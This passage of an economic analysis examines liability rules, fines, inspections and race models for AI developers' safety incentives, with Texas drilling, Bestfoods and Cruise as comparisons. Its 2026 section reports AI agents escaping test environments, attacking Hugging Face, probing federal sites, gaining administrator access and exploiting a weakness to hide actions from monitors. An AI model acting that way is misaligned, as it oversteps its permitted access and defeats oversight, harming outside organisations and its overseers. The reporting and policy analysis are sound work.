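| Damages for each dollar of harm | $1 | $2 |
| Expected damages | $2 million | $8 million |
| Developer's total expected cost | $2 million | $9 million |

Investigating would prevent $12 million of expected harm for $1 million. But it would cost the developer $7 million more than staying ignorant, so the developer doesn't investigate.

The example leaves out two reasons to investigate. First, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, a developer can use its tests to show that it was careful. If courts excused every developer that had investigated and repaired its model, investigating would cost only $1 million, less than the $2 million cost of not investigating. With the other figures unchanged, this defence would have to succeed more than seven times in eight to change the developer's decision.

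The other reason is the developer's own losses, since finding a flaw early protects the business if the flaw would also drive away customers. In the example, the developer investigates despite the lawsuits if repairing a flaw saves it more than $35 million of its own losses. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore strongest for dangers that hurt other people and leave the developer's business largely intact.

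Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Society depends on them to discover dangers that outsiders do not yet understand well, such as AI systems that evade human control. He warns against assuming that AI companies are much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he doesn't claim that they act only out of self-interest.

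### Strict liability and a duty to investigate

One possible answer is strict liability. If victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, records of what it knew should matter less. But victims still have to prove that the model caused their injuries, and for this they may need the same records. Changing the rule in the example gives these expected costs:

| Rule | Doesn't investigate | Investigates |
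|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with punitive damages | $2 million | $9 million |
| Strict liability, victims' chance still 10% without the records | $2 million | $5 million |
| Strict liability, chance rises to 40% without the records | $8 million | $5 million |
| The same, with punitive damages for a known flaw | $8 million | $9 million |

Victims have a 50% chance of proving their case with the developer's records in every row, and the middle two rows exclude punitive damages. Strict liability makes investigation worthwhile for the developer only when victims can often win without those records and the developer doesn't face heavy punitive damages for what it learned.

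Ramakrishnan therefore thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem at most. Legislatures could abolish punitive damages, but he considers this a serious drawback because compensation alone can leave developers with too little reason to be careful. He also argues that strict liability could make matters worse. If a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to show which model the attacker used, whereas access through the developer's own servers can leave a log. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh the advantage of being hard to trace against the possibility that a jury might find this riskier form of release careless. Strict liability would remove that deterrent.

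The problem may be less severe than this, because Ramakrishnan also reports that courts often relax the proof of causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. In *Zuchowicz* (1998), an appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, this was enough to support a finding that the negligence caused it. If courts treated a failure to test the same way, victims would need the missing records less. Under a negligence rule, the developer in the example would investigate once victims' chance of winning without its records passed 45%.

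The law could also penalise a developer for failing to look for harm. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that loses a lawsuit and either did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or did not hire competent, independent investigators. But the developer would pay these damages only if the victims won, which is unlikely when the developer did not know about the harm. In the example, the model has a flaw 20% of the time and the victims then win 10% of the time, so the developer would pay the extra damages only 2% of the time. They would have to exceed $350 million to outweigh the $7 million advantage of not knowing.

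A direct duty to investigate would need a much smaller penalty. If a regulator could always tell whether the developer had investigated, a fine of just over $7 million would be enough, because the developer would owe it whether or not anyone was hurt. However, a developer that feared the results could comply by choosing tests that were unlikely to find anything. This is a good reason for Ramakrishnan's preferred solution of requiring developers to investigate and giving government officials or independent firms the power to check that they do it properly.

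### The executives who decide

Executives decide whether a company skips a test, but its shareholders bear most of the cost of an accident, so the two groups may disagree about which precautions are worthwhile. Ramakrishnan thinks the liability rule can influence internal arguments about precautions. Under negligence, the company's chief lawyer can tell the other executives that careful testing offers some protection against a bankrupting judgment. Under strict liability, the lawyer can't say this, and more of the decisions may fall to businesspeople and programmers who are less sensitive to legal risk.

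A threat to the company's survival can even make its leaders more reckless. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion expects a court to order it to pay $150 billion for an accident. If it does nothing, its owners will lose their entire stake. A rushed launch has a 20% chance of earning another $100 billion and an 80% chance of losing $50 billion, for an average loss of $20 billion. The launch is still attractive to the owners, because success would leave them with $50 billion and failure would leave them no worse off than doing nothing. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection. He thinks some of the temptation would remain even if the company expected a government rescue, because its executives and directors could still lose a great deal of money, and perhaps status and power, if it became insolvent.

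Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could pass laws making executives and directors personally liable after certain catastrophes. Under one proposal, they would be liable if the company had not employed competent, independent investigators to look regularly for that kind of danger. Under another, they would be liable if the company had left out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that could plausibly have prevented the disaster. He doubts that any such change could fully offset the incentives that liability creates.

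Personal liability has the same limit as company liability, on a smaller scale. For example, suppose an executive has $100 million, including a 1% stake in the company, and the probability of a disaster is 0.2%. Hiring investigators would remove the executive's liability, and this protection is worth at most $200,000 on average. If the investigators cost the company $5 million, the executive's share is $50,000, so the executive hires them. But if they also delay a launch and the total cost to the company exceeds $20 million, the executive does better without them. If the company can insure or reimburse its executives, an even shorter delay is enough to make them decide against hiring investigators.

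## What accidents have cost firms, and whether they became safer

In theory, a firm that has to pay for the damage it causes takes more care than one that can avoid paying. Two studies test this in older industries. One examines oil drillers after Texas made it harder for them to avoid paying for damage, and the other examines factories after a court ruling made it easier for their owners to do so. AI developers have also had expensive accidents, but so far too few for a similar comparison.

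### Texas drillers who could no longer walk away

When an oil well stops producing, its operator has to seal it, because an open well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. This typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary. Many operators in Texas were too small to pay. Around 2000, a fifth of the state's operators took in less than about $27,000 a year. A firm like that could pump until the oil ran out, go bankrupt and leave the well for the state to seal.

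In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring drilling operators to hold a bond or similar guarantee, so that somebody else would pay if they could not. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when firms could no longer avoid costs by being unable to pay them. The guarantee was more expensive for dangerous firms. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the premium according to a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

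Texas operators renew their licences every year, in a month that the regulator assigns. After the bond rule took effect in March 2002, each operator needed a bond from its next renewal. For a year, firms with bonds therefore worked alongside similar firms that did not need one yet, and no firm had chosen which group it was in.

In the paper's online appendix, Boomhower reports that the share of operators leaving the industry rose from about one in ten a year to one in six. Nearly all of the increase came from small firms:

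| Size of operator | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Once they had bonds, the smallest four-fifths of operators also produced about 5% less oil and gas than similar firms still waiting to renew their licences. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output in the three years before or the three years after, so the bond probably caused the difference.

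The environmental improvements were larger. After the rule, firms that left the industry abandoned between 2 and 3 unsealed wells for every 100 leases (rights to drill on a piece of land) they had operated, down from about 8 before it. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%, while large drillers showed no meaningful change. Blowouts, in which oil or gas bursts out of a well, fell by 69%.

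The blowout figure is the least certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to particular operators, so he compared the whole state before and after June 2001. The law passed that month, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Something else could have changed in Texas at the same time. When he used Louisiana as a comparison, he still estimated a large fall, of 51%.

Some of the improvement came from careless firms leaving rather than reforming. Among leases held by the smallest three-fifths of operators, 15.6% changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. The public is safer whether a dangerous firm reforms or closes, but developers in Han and colleagues' race model cannot leave the race and can only choose how carefully to run it.

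The largest operators hardly reacted, presumably because they could already afford to pay for most of the damage they might cause. A leading AI developer could likewise pay for an accident that costs a few million dollars, but if the accident costs trillions, the developer is as unable to pay as the smallest drillers were.

A firm can also get rid of a liability before paying for it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas wells with low revenue are especially likely to be sold to firms with lower revenue. The wells produce about as much after the sale, but the new owners are less likely to seal them.

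### Parent companies freed from their subsidiaries' bills

In 1998, the Supreme Court changed liability in the opposite direction in *United States v. Bestfoods*, a case about who pays to clean up toxic waste when the subsidiary that left it has no money. The average clean-up on the federal priority list costs $43 million. Courts in some parts of the country had made a parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or simply had the power to. The Supreme Court decided that ordinary control was not enough, and that a parent had to pay only if it operated the polluting site itself or abused the legal separation between the two companies.

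Courts in the rest of the country had already protected parent companies in much the same way, so the ruling changed little there. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' plants increased toxic pollution by 5% to 9% relative to plants in these other regions. The study covers ground pollution from 1994 to 2003, and this is the kind of pollution that these clean-ups mainly deal with.

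Akey and Appel used data on nearly 7,000 parent companies to compare plants that had the same parent but were in different regions. The newly protected plants made fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, which saved their parents money on precautions. Such changes appeared in about 5% of the records on average, and the ruling lowered that share by between 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points. Akey and Appel found no sign that these plants produced more goods or employed more people.

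Two further results make it more likely that the ruling was responsible. Plants without a parent company in the same regions faced the same local conditions but did not pollute more. Among the subsidiaries, the increase came from those that were slow to pay their suppliers. These are the firms most likely to run out of money, and a parent's protection matters only if that happens.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The percentages are hard to convert into pounds of waste because about 85% of the records show no ground pollution, and because the researchers analysed the logarithm of the amount, which compresses the largest values.

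Investors appear to have valued the protection. In the week or two after the Court heard arguments in the case, shares in companies with many affected plants rose by roughly 1% more than shares in other companies. They did not rise again after the ruling, perhaps because investors had already guessed the result. Pollution also increased mainly in companies whose executives' pay rose most when the share price became more volatile. That fits the earlier point that executives and owners may want different amounts of risk. Akey and Appel advise caution about this result, because when they split the companies by executive pay, the affected subsidiaries differed in several ways from the comparison subsidiaries.

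The effect looks small beside the changes in Texas, but the ruling removed much less expected loss than the Texas insurance requirement added. A subsidiary that could pay for its own clean-up still had to, and other federal rules still covered waste at working plants. In Texas, many firms that could not have paid for the damage from a single well had to insure against it.

Regulators may also avoid penalizing financially weak firms. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes fossil fuel companies with such large clean-up obligations that regulators avoid enforcing the law against them, because a penalty could force the company into liquidation and leave taxpayers to clean up its wells and mines. Akey and Appel suspect that after *Bestfoods* the government may likewise have been reluctant to pursue subsidiaries close to insolvency.

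Both studies support the claim that firms take more care when they expect to bear more of the loss. But neither industry is a race for a single prize. A driller that spends more on safety earns less on each barrel, while an AI developer that does so might lose its whole market to a faster rival. The same change in liability would therefore probably have less effect on developers in a close race. The studies also measure how firms respond to possible future losses, not how they behave after an accident.

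### Cruise

The clearest case of an accident ruining an AI business involves Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped operating driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme.

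Cruise agreed to pay about $2.1 million in penalties over what it had told officials, or failed to tell them, about the collision: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge. These sums were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise since 2016, or the more than $30 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2021. The damage to Cruise came from losing its permission to operate and the trust of regulators and passengers.

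Counting the whole investment as the cost of one accident would overstate the accident's effect. Cruise had been losing more than a billion dollars a year before the collision. When General Motors ended the programme, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident made both problems worse, but a company in a stronger position might have survived it, and Cruise might eventually have closed without it.

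Cruise replaced its leaders, updated its software and went back to testing with human drivers on board. But the programme ended before it had carried passengers without a driver again, so there is no later safety record to compare with the old one. The danger from Cruise ended because it left the market, as with the weakest drillers in Texas.

Its main rival, Waymo, kept operating and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. A competitor could therefore still win much of the prize, as in the version of the race model in which the survivor takes it.

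### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

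The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and announced this about three weeks later. Press reports in late September said OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

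The pauses seem to have cost OpenAI little for a company of its size. In August, press reports put its revenue at more than $40 billion a year. Customers could keep using its existing models while training stopped, but even losing all its revenue for 11 days would have cost it about $1.2 billion, or 0.14% of the $852 billion at which investors had valued it in March. By the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors had not yet paid that price, and OpenAI might have asked for more without the accidents. Still, there is no sign of the kind of collapse that the race models call a "setback".

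A pause harms a firm in a race mainly through lost time. If the winner takes the whole prize, losing 11 days could in principle cost a firm far more than $1.2 billion. Whether OpenAI fell behind depends on what its competitors did in the meantime, and at least one of them had also slowed some of its work that summer.

That competitor was Anthropic. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their own systems hacked into places they should not have. Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly. It halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A Reuters source put its revenue at more than $65 billion a year at the end of July, and it released a new model on 1 September. Anthropic has not published what the pauses cost,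 and nothing suggests they threatened the company.

OpenAI's legal costs could still grow. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported in September that a public interest law group had sued the company. California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

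California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200,000. If it instead counted every person OpenAI had misled, the penalty could reach billions of dollars, although it would take about 3.4 million violations to reach 1% of the March valuation. An order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models might cost the company more than the penalty, because it could last much longer than 11 days.

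Much of the damage from these accidents fell on others. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each may have had to investigate and repair its own systems. The California Attorney General alleges that a swarm of OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, which would be closer to a personal setback.

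If OpenAI is right that every major laboratory has this problem, an accident may cost a developer even less. Cruise's passengers had alternatives, but a customer who leaves one AI developer because its agents got out of control gains little by moving to another with the same problem.

### Whether the developers became safer

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The company says it repaired these flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. According to ANI, it said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There may still be routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would notice.

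There is little independent confirmation. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of an earlier pilot review. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified this.

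The number of incidents is a poor guide to whether OpenAI has become safer. Many of those it disclosed in the autumn had happened in the summer, before the latest repairs, and OpenAI found them by reviewing its models' past activity. A developer that searches harder will report more accidents even if fewer are happening. The September escape is more informative because it happened after the first pause. It shows that OpenAI's summer changes did not prevent all escapes, but it does not show whether they made escapes less common.

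Searching for losses of control also creates legal risk. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own figure of more than 80 such losses as evidence against it, much as Ramakrishnan feared that a developer's records would help the people suing it. But the complaint also accuses the company of withholding information, so staying silent is legally risky too.

A voluntary pause is weaker evidence of deterrence than a forced one. California's regulator decided when Cruise could return to the road, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when its new safeguards were good enough. Companies usually pause by choice only when they can bear the losses, so the voluntary pauses that outsiders see will tend to be those with small losses. But Condon describes growing pressure on AI laboratories from politicians and technical experts, so OpenAI may have paused partly to avoid a longer stop imposed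 by someone else.

An accident can also make other developers more careful. For a regulator, this may matter more than reforming the company that had the accident, because one firm's loss might then restrain a whole industry. The evidence for this effect is poor. Major AI companies signed a White House agreement on responsible development after the Hugging Face attack, but it is not binding. Anthropic's halted tests were a real setback, but Anthropic had had accidents of its own, as had Meta. Since all three companies had accidents, it is hard to say what any of them would have done if it had only seen accidents elsewhere.

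Even if rivals do change, they may have learned something rather than become afraid. While testing its defences, OpenAI found and reported a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Other companies could then install a repaired version, which made them safer whether or not they feared losses like OpenAI's. Even a developer that ignored its own risk of setback could have benefited.

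### Why the cases cannot supply a setback risk

Estimating the setback risk in the race model requires knowing how many developers have always skipped precautions and how many of those were ruined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were not ruined, and they don't belong in either count because all three take some precautions.

Even if they did fit, three companies would say very little. Suppose that each faced the same setback risk, independently of the others. If the risk were 63%, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that all three survived. By the usual statistical standard, their survival therefore only rules out risks higher than that. With larger numbers, the upper limits would be:

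| Developers observed | Number ruined | Highest setback risk not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 63% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 1 | 5% |

The record of three companies does not show whether the risk is above or below 34%, the lowest threshold in the main short race. Adding Cruise would not help much, because robotaxis face different dangers and need permits that language models do not.

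We can't infer the size of the risk from OpenAI's decision to pause either. If the September pause cost $1.2 billion and the company stood to lose $852 billion, pausing was worthwhile as long as it removed at least a 0.14% chance of ruin. A company that feared a 50% chance of ruin would have made the same choice. OpenAI might also have paused to satisfy regulators or its own staff, without expecting ruin.

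The count of more than 80 losses of control is not a probability either. Calculating one would require dividing the count by the number of tests in which agents could have escaped. Most of the incidents may also have cost OpenAI almost nothing, and the chance that such an incident destroys the company would need a separate estimate. No AI developer has yet been destroyed by an accident with a language model.

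Boomhower could measure the effect of the Texas rule because it began to apply to thousands of firms in different months, which the firms did not choose. A handful of AI developers had accidents within the same few months, under the same public pressure, while their systems were rapidly becoming more capable. If they have fewer accidents next year, better precautions will be only one possible reason.

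## Penalties, detection, commitments and insurance added to setback risk

The accidents of 2026 do not show how likely a careless AI developer is to ruin itself. If that risk is too low to keep developers careful, a government can add a penalty, most simply a fine for skipping precautions. The race model gives some idea of how large the penalty would have to be.

### How large a penalty has to be

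In the short race with a setback risk of 60%, a developer with a Safe rival earns 61.0 per round by skipping precautions and 51 by taking them, so a penalty averaging about 10 per round is enough to keep developers taking precautions if they all already do. With an Unsafe rival, a developer earns 30.8 by skipping precautions and 0.6 by taking them, so the penalty has to exceed 30.2 to make it take them. Safe becomes risk-dominant at a penalty of about 20, halfway between these two thresholds. For comparison, the whole prize is worth 100 per round to a developer that takes 100 rounds to win it.

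The same subtraction, applied to Han and colleagues' payoffs at other levels of risk, gives these penalties per round:

| Setback risk | All-Safe becomes an equilibrium | Safe becomes risk-dominant | All-Unsafe stops being an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.2 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 0.3 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 53.3 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 20.1 | 30.2 |
| 0.7 | none needed | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.9 | none needed | none needed | 7.1 |

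At a setback risk of 10%, the penalty has to supply nearly all the deterrence. The order of the columns also reverses, because a developer then gains more by beating a Safe rival than by keeping up with an Unsafe one. A penalty of 75 would divide the industry, because each developer would do best by choosing the opposite of its rival.

The penalty needed depends on how many developers already take precautions. At a setback risk of 60%, a penalty of 25 makes Safe risk-dominant, but if no one else takes precautions, the first developer to do so would still earn 0.6 while the others earned about 5.8. Developers who took precautions would earn more than the others only after about a quarter of the industry had adopted them. A penalty just above 30 would make precautions worthwhile even for the first developer to take them.

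The setback thresholds hardly changed with the size of the prize, but these penalties would have to be about ten times larger if the prize were ten times larger. A setback destroys the prize, so the loss grows with the prize's value, while a fine set by law stays the same. A fine that deters firms competing for a modest market may therefore not deter them once they expect a much bigger market.

An Unsafe race lasts about 67 rounds, so the penalties at 60% are equivalent to single fines of roughly 660, 1,340 and 2,010 for the whole race, against a prize of 10,000. If developers compare their totals for the race instead of averages per round, a careful industry stays careful without a fine, a fine of about 490 makes Safe risk-dominant, and reforming a careless industry still takes 2,010.

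### Fines and inspections

A developer pays a fine only if somebody catches it, so the fine has to rise as inspections become less reliable. At a setback risk of 60%, these single fines have the same effect:

| Chance of catching a careless developer during the race | Keeps a careful industry careful | Makes Safe risk-dominant | Makes precautions the better reply to a careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|
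| 100% | 660 | 1,340 | 2,010 |
| 50% | 1,330 | 2,680 | 4,030 |
| 20% | 3,320 | 6,690 | 10,070 |
| 10% | 6,640 | 13,390 | 20,130 |

A government can save on inspectors by raising the fine, but only up to what the developer can pay. If the developer owns nothing outside the race, the most a regulator can do is confiscate everything it has won, and a developer that has already suffered a setback has nothing left to confiscate. Confiscation then works exactly like a second source of setbacks. The regulator has to catch at least 16% of careless developers to keep a careful industry careful, 44% to make Safe risk-dominant, and 98% to make precautions the better reply to a careless rival.

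Repeated inspections make high detection rates less far-fetched. If inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing carelessness in any one round, and the chances are independent, they will catch 97% of developers that are careless throughout a race. Even with a 1% chance per round, they will catch almost half.

Frequent inspections do much less to deter a developer that skips precautions in only two rounds. Two rounds are enough to take the whole prize from a Safe rival, which raises the developer's expected total from 5,100 to about 9,980. An average fine of 30 per careless round would take back only 60 of that gain, and the average fine would have to be about 2,440 per careless round to remove all of it. The regulator could instead deny the prize to any developer it caught skipping precautions, but to deter a two-round lapse it would have to catch it about half the time.

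Detection has milder consequences in Han and colleagues' 2020 race model. An Unsafe developer caught being careless earns nothing in that round, and a Safe rival gets the whole market, but the Unsafe developer keeps its lead and can still win the prize.

In a short race, this is almost no punishment. At a setback risk of 60%, an Unsafe developer with a Safe rival earns 61.0 per round if nobody ever detects it, and 60 if somebody detects it every single time. It would have earned 51 by taking precautions. In the million-step race, the income from each round is nearly all there is to earn, and the result is completely different. The table gives the setback risk above which Always Safe is risk-dominant:

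| Chance of detection in each round | 100-step race | 1,000,000-step race |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.76 | 0 |

In the long race, a 50% detection rate makes Safe risk-dominant even if carelessness never causes an accident. Detection halves an Unsafe developer's sales, and the lost customers go to its rival if the rival is Safe. A Safe developer with an Unsafe rival therefore earns 1.8 per round after paying for precautions, three times as much as without detection.

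The supplement to the 2020 paper also includes a harsher rule, under which a detected developer loses its income for many later rounds. This rule didn't change the results for the short race, because the developer still kept the prize. In the long race, it had the same effect as detecting carelessness in every round. Han and colleagues warn that close monitoring of a long race can lower developers' average earnings when the setback risk is small.

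### Developers that punish or reward each other

If the prize goes to whoever is fastest, a penalty on speed should work better than a penalty on income. Han and colleagues tested this in their follow-up on incentives, in which developers punish and reward each other. A careful developer might report a careless competitor to the authorities or the press, or refuse to work with it. It might reward another careful developer by sharing knowledge or staff.

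Punishers always take precautions. After a rival has skipped them, a punisher slows the rival down from the next round on, at some cost to its own speed. The paper's formulas give these results at a setback risk of 60%, with speeds in steps per round:

| What the careful developer does | Its own speed | Careless rival's speed | It earns per round | Careless rival earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
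| Nothing | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 61.0 |
| Gives up 1 step to slow the rival by 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 21.8 |
| Gives up 1.5 or more to slow the rival by the same amount | 0 or less | 0 or less | −1.0 | 0 |
| Gives up 0.3 to slow the rival by 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 71.5 | 1.7 |

Punishment can work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the rival. If a punisher brings both developers to a halt, neither wins the prize, so the rival gains nothing by being careless. Two punishers have no reason to slow each other down, so they earn the usual payoff of 51. In the paper's formula, this punishment lowers the threshold for risk dominance from 0.78 to 0.33, which removes the dilemma zone. A milder punishment, in which the punisher gives up one step to take one step from the rival, lowers the threshold only to about 0.60.

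Even then, carelessness keeps coming back. In simulations with this one-for-one punishment and a 75% setback risk, careless developers still made up 34% of the population on average. Punishers can displace careless developers, but once they have, careful developers that never punish earn just as much as punishers. These non-punishers can spread by chance, and careless newcomers can then exploit them.

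A rewarder also always takes precautions, but it gives speed to a rival that has done the same. It doesn't slow a careless rival, so against one it earns no more than any other careful developer. What rewards can do is speed up a careful pair. Rewarders are risk-dominant over careless developers when

p > 1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost)/(3s).

If helping slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient, the threshold stays at 0.78. It falls to 0.67 if each developer gains half a step more than it loses, and to 0.33 if the net gain is two steps. Rewards therefore have to speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. For example, a firm could share a safety tool that took it months to build but that another firm can install in an afternoon.

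Rewarders hardly ever survive. Suppose each gives up 1.5 steps to provide a rival with 3, so that two rewarders both move at 2.5 steps per round. A careful developer that accepts the help but gives none moves at 4 and wins the whole prize. Before they disappear, however, rewarders can displace the careless developers, leaving an industry of careful ones. With these numbers and a setback risk of 75%, careless developers made up 16% of the population when rewarders were available and 26% when punishers were. When rewarders gave up one step for each step a rival gained, 90% of the population was careless.

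Han and colleagues worry mainly that punishment can deter carelessness too strongly. A punisher that gives up 0.3 to take away 1 wins the race outright, so imitation favours it even if carelessness carries no risk. At a setback risk of 25%, two careless developers earn 57.8 per round and two punishers earn 51, so by this measure punishment reduces developers' earnings by about 12%. Rewards caused no such loss in the simulations. The researchers therefore prefer rewards when a technology's risk is still unknown, and strong penalties when the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

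The case against punishing low-risk developers again depends on averaging earnings per round. Over one whole race at a setback risk of 25%, two careless developers can expect to earn 3,850 each, while two careful ones can expect 5,100 each. Punishment would then raise developers' earnings. Han and colleagues mention, but do not model, a more practical reason to be wary of letting competitors punish one another, which is that a firm may slow its rivals down, even by hacking them, just to get ahead.

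### Voluntary commitments

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a way to punish carelessness only where it hurts developers. (The journal issue is dated 2022.) Before each race, two developers can agree to take precautions throughout. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and only someone who has accepted it can be punished for breaking it. A developer can follow one of five strategies:

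- It signs, keeps its word and punishes a rival that breaks the agreement.
- It signs and keeps its word but never punishes.
- It signs and then skips precautions anyway.
- It refuses to sign and skips precautions openly.
- It refuses to sign but always takes precautions.

Honest signatories protect themselves by skipping precautions whenever a rival refuses to sign, which reduces what a careless developer can gain by refusing. At a setback risk of 60%, a careless developer would earn 61.0 per round against a rival that was always careful. Against an honest signatory, it earns 30.8 because the rival is just as fast, while two honest signatories earn 51 each. Leaving aside any cost of signing, the agreement earns developers more than open carelessness once the setback risk passes about 34%. At lower risks, openly careless developers earn more per round, and nobody punishes them.

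In the simulations, developers that refused to sign and skipped precautions dominated when the risk was low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, signatories that punished cheats dominated. At higher risks, most developers took precautions without signing anything. Han and colleagues compared these voluntary agreements with compulsory rules, under which every developer had to take precautions and punishers could sanction any that did not. The voluntary agreements left careless developers alone at low risk and, at a setback risk of 60%, usually produced less carelessness than the compulsory rules did.

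Whether a commitment works depends on what happens to a developer that signs it and then cheats. The cheat loses speed in the same way as a punished developer in the earlier model, so the table above also shows how much a cheat loses. If a punisher gives up 0.3 to take away 1, the cheat's earnings at 60% risk fall from 61.0 to 1.7 and the punisher takes the prize, so cheats cannot survive. If the punisher has to give up a full step, the cheat earns 21.8, still much less than the 51 it would get by keeping its word. But in an industry full of cheats, the first developer to start punishing would lose 1 per round while the cheats earned 30.8 from each other. Cheating can therefore persist even though nobody gains by being the first to cheat.

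An outside institution avoids part of this problem, because no developer has to slow itself down to enforce the agreement. Han and colleagues suggest that the European Union or the United Nations might take this role. In their simulations, institutional sanctions worked much like punishment by rivals. Cutting the speed penalty from 1 to 0.5 made the sanctions less effective in the dilemma zone. The smaller penalty only slows a developer that breaks the agreement to the speed of a careful one.

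The White House agreement that major AI companies signed in September 2026 had no legal penalties behind it. In this model, companies would have an incentive to sign such an agreement and then cheat, unless customers or investors punished them for breaking their word. Signatories in the model also respond unusually harshly when a rival refuses to join, by abandoning their own precautions. A company that cared about accidents might not do that, and its rivals would then have less reason to sign.

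### Making rivals cover the shortfall

None of these penalties can take more from a developer than it owns, so the judgment-proof problem remains. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one company caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the other developers would have to pay the rest. The idea comes from the funds through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer.

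The $3 billion precaution in the earlier example cuts the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. A developer worth $800 billion saves only $0.8 billion in expected losses by taking it and so refuses. If four other developers of the same size had to cover the damages it could not pay, a disaster would ruin them too. Each would therefore gain $0.8 billion if the first developer took the precaution, for a total of $3.2 billion. The first developer needs only $2.2 billion to make the precaution worthwhile, so its rivals would profit by paying it that much.

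The developer's own incentive has not changed, but four well-informed competitors now have a reason to watch it and press it to be careful. Friedman expects them to sign safety agreements, arrange outside audits and share tools that make AI systems safer. A company normally has little reason to develop a tool that its competitors can copy for free, but here it gains whenever a rival uses the tool. Developers might also set up a joint insurance fund, as large American law firms have done, with better cover for members that take more precautions. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law so that developers can cooperate without fear of prosecution.

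Any three of the four rivals in the example could finance the precaution, so each might hold back and hope that the others paid. If there were only two rivals, they would together pay at most $1.6 billion, and the precaution would remain unprofitable. The scheme therefore requires enough companies to cover the loss, but not so many that they can't reach an agreement.

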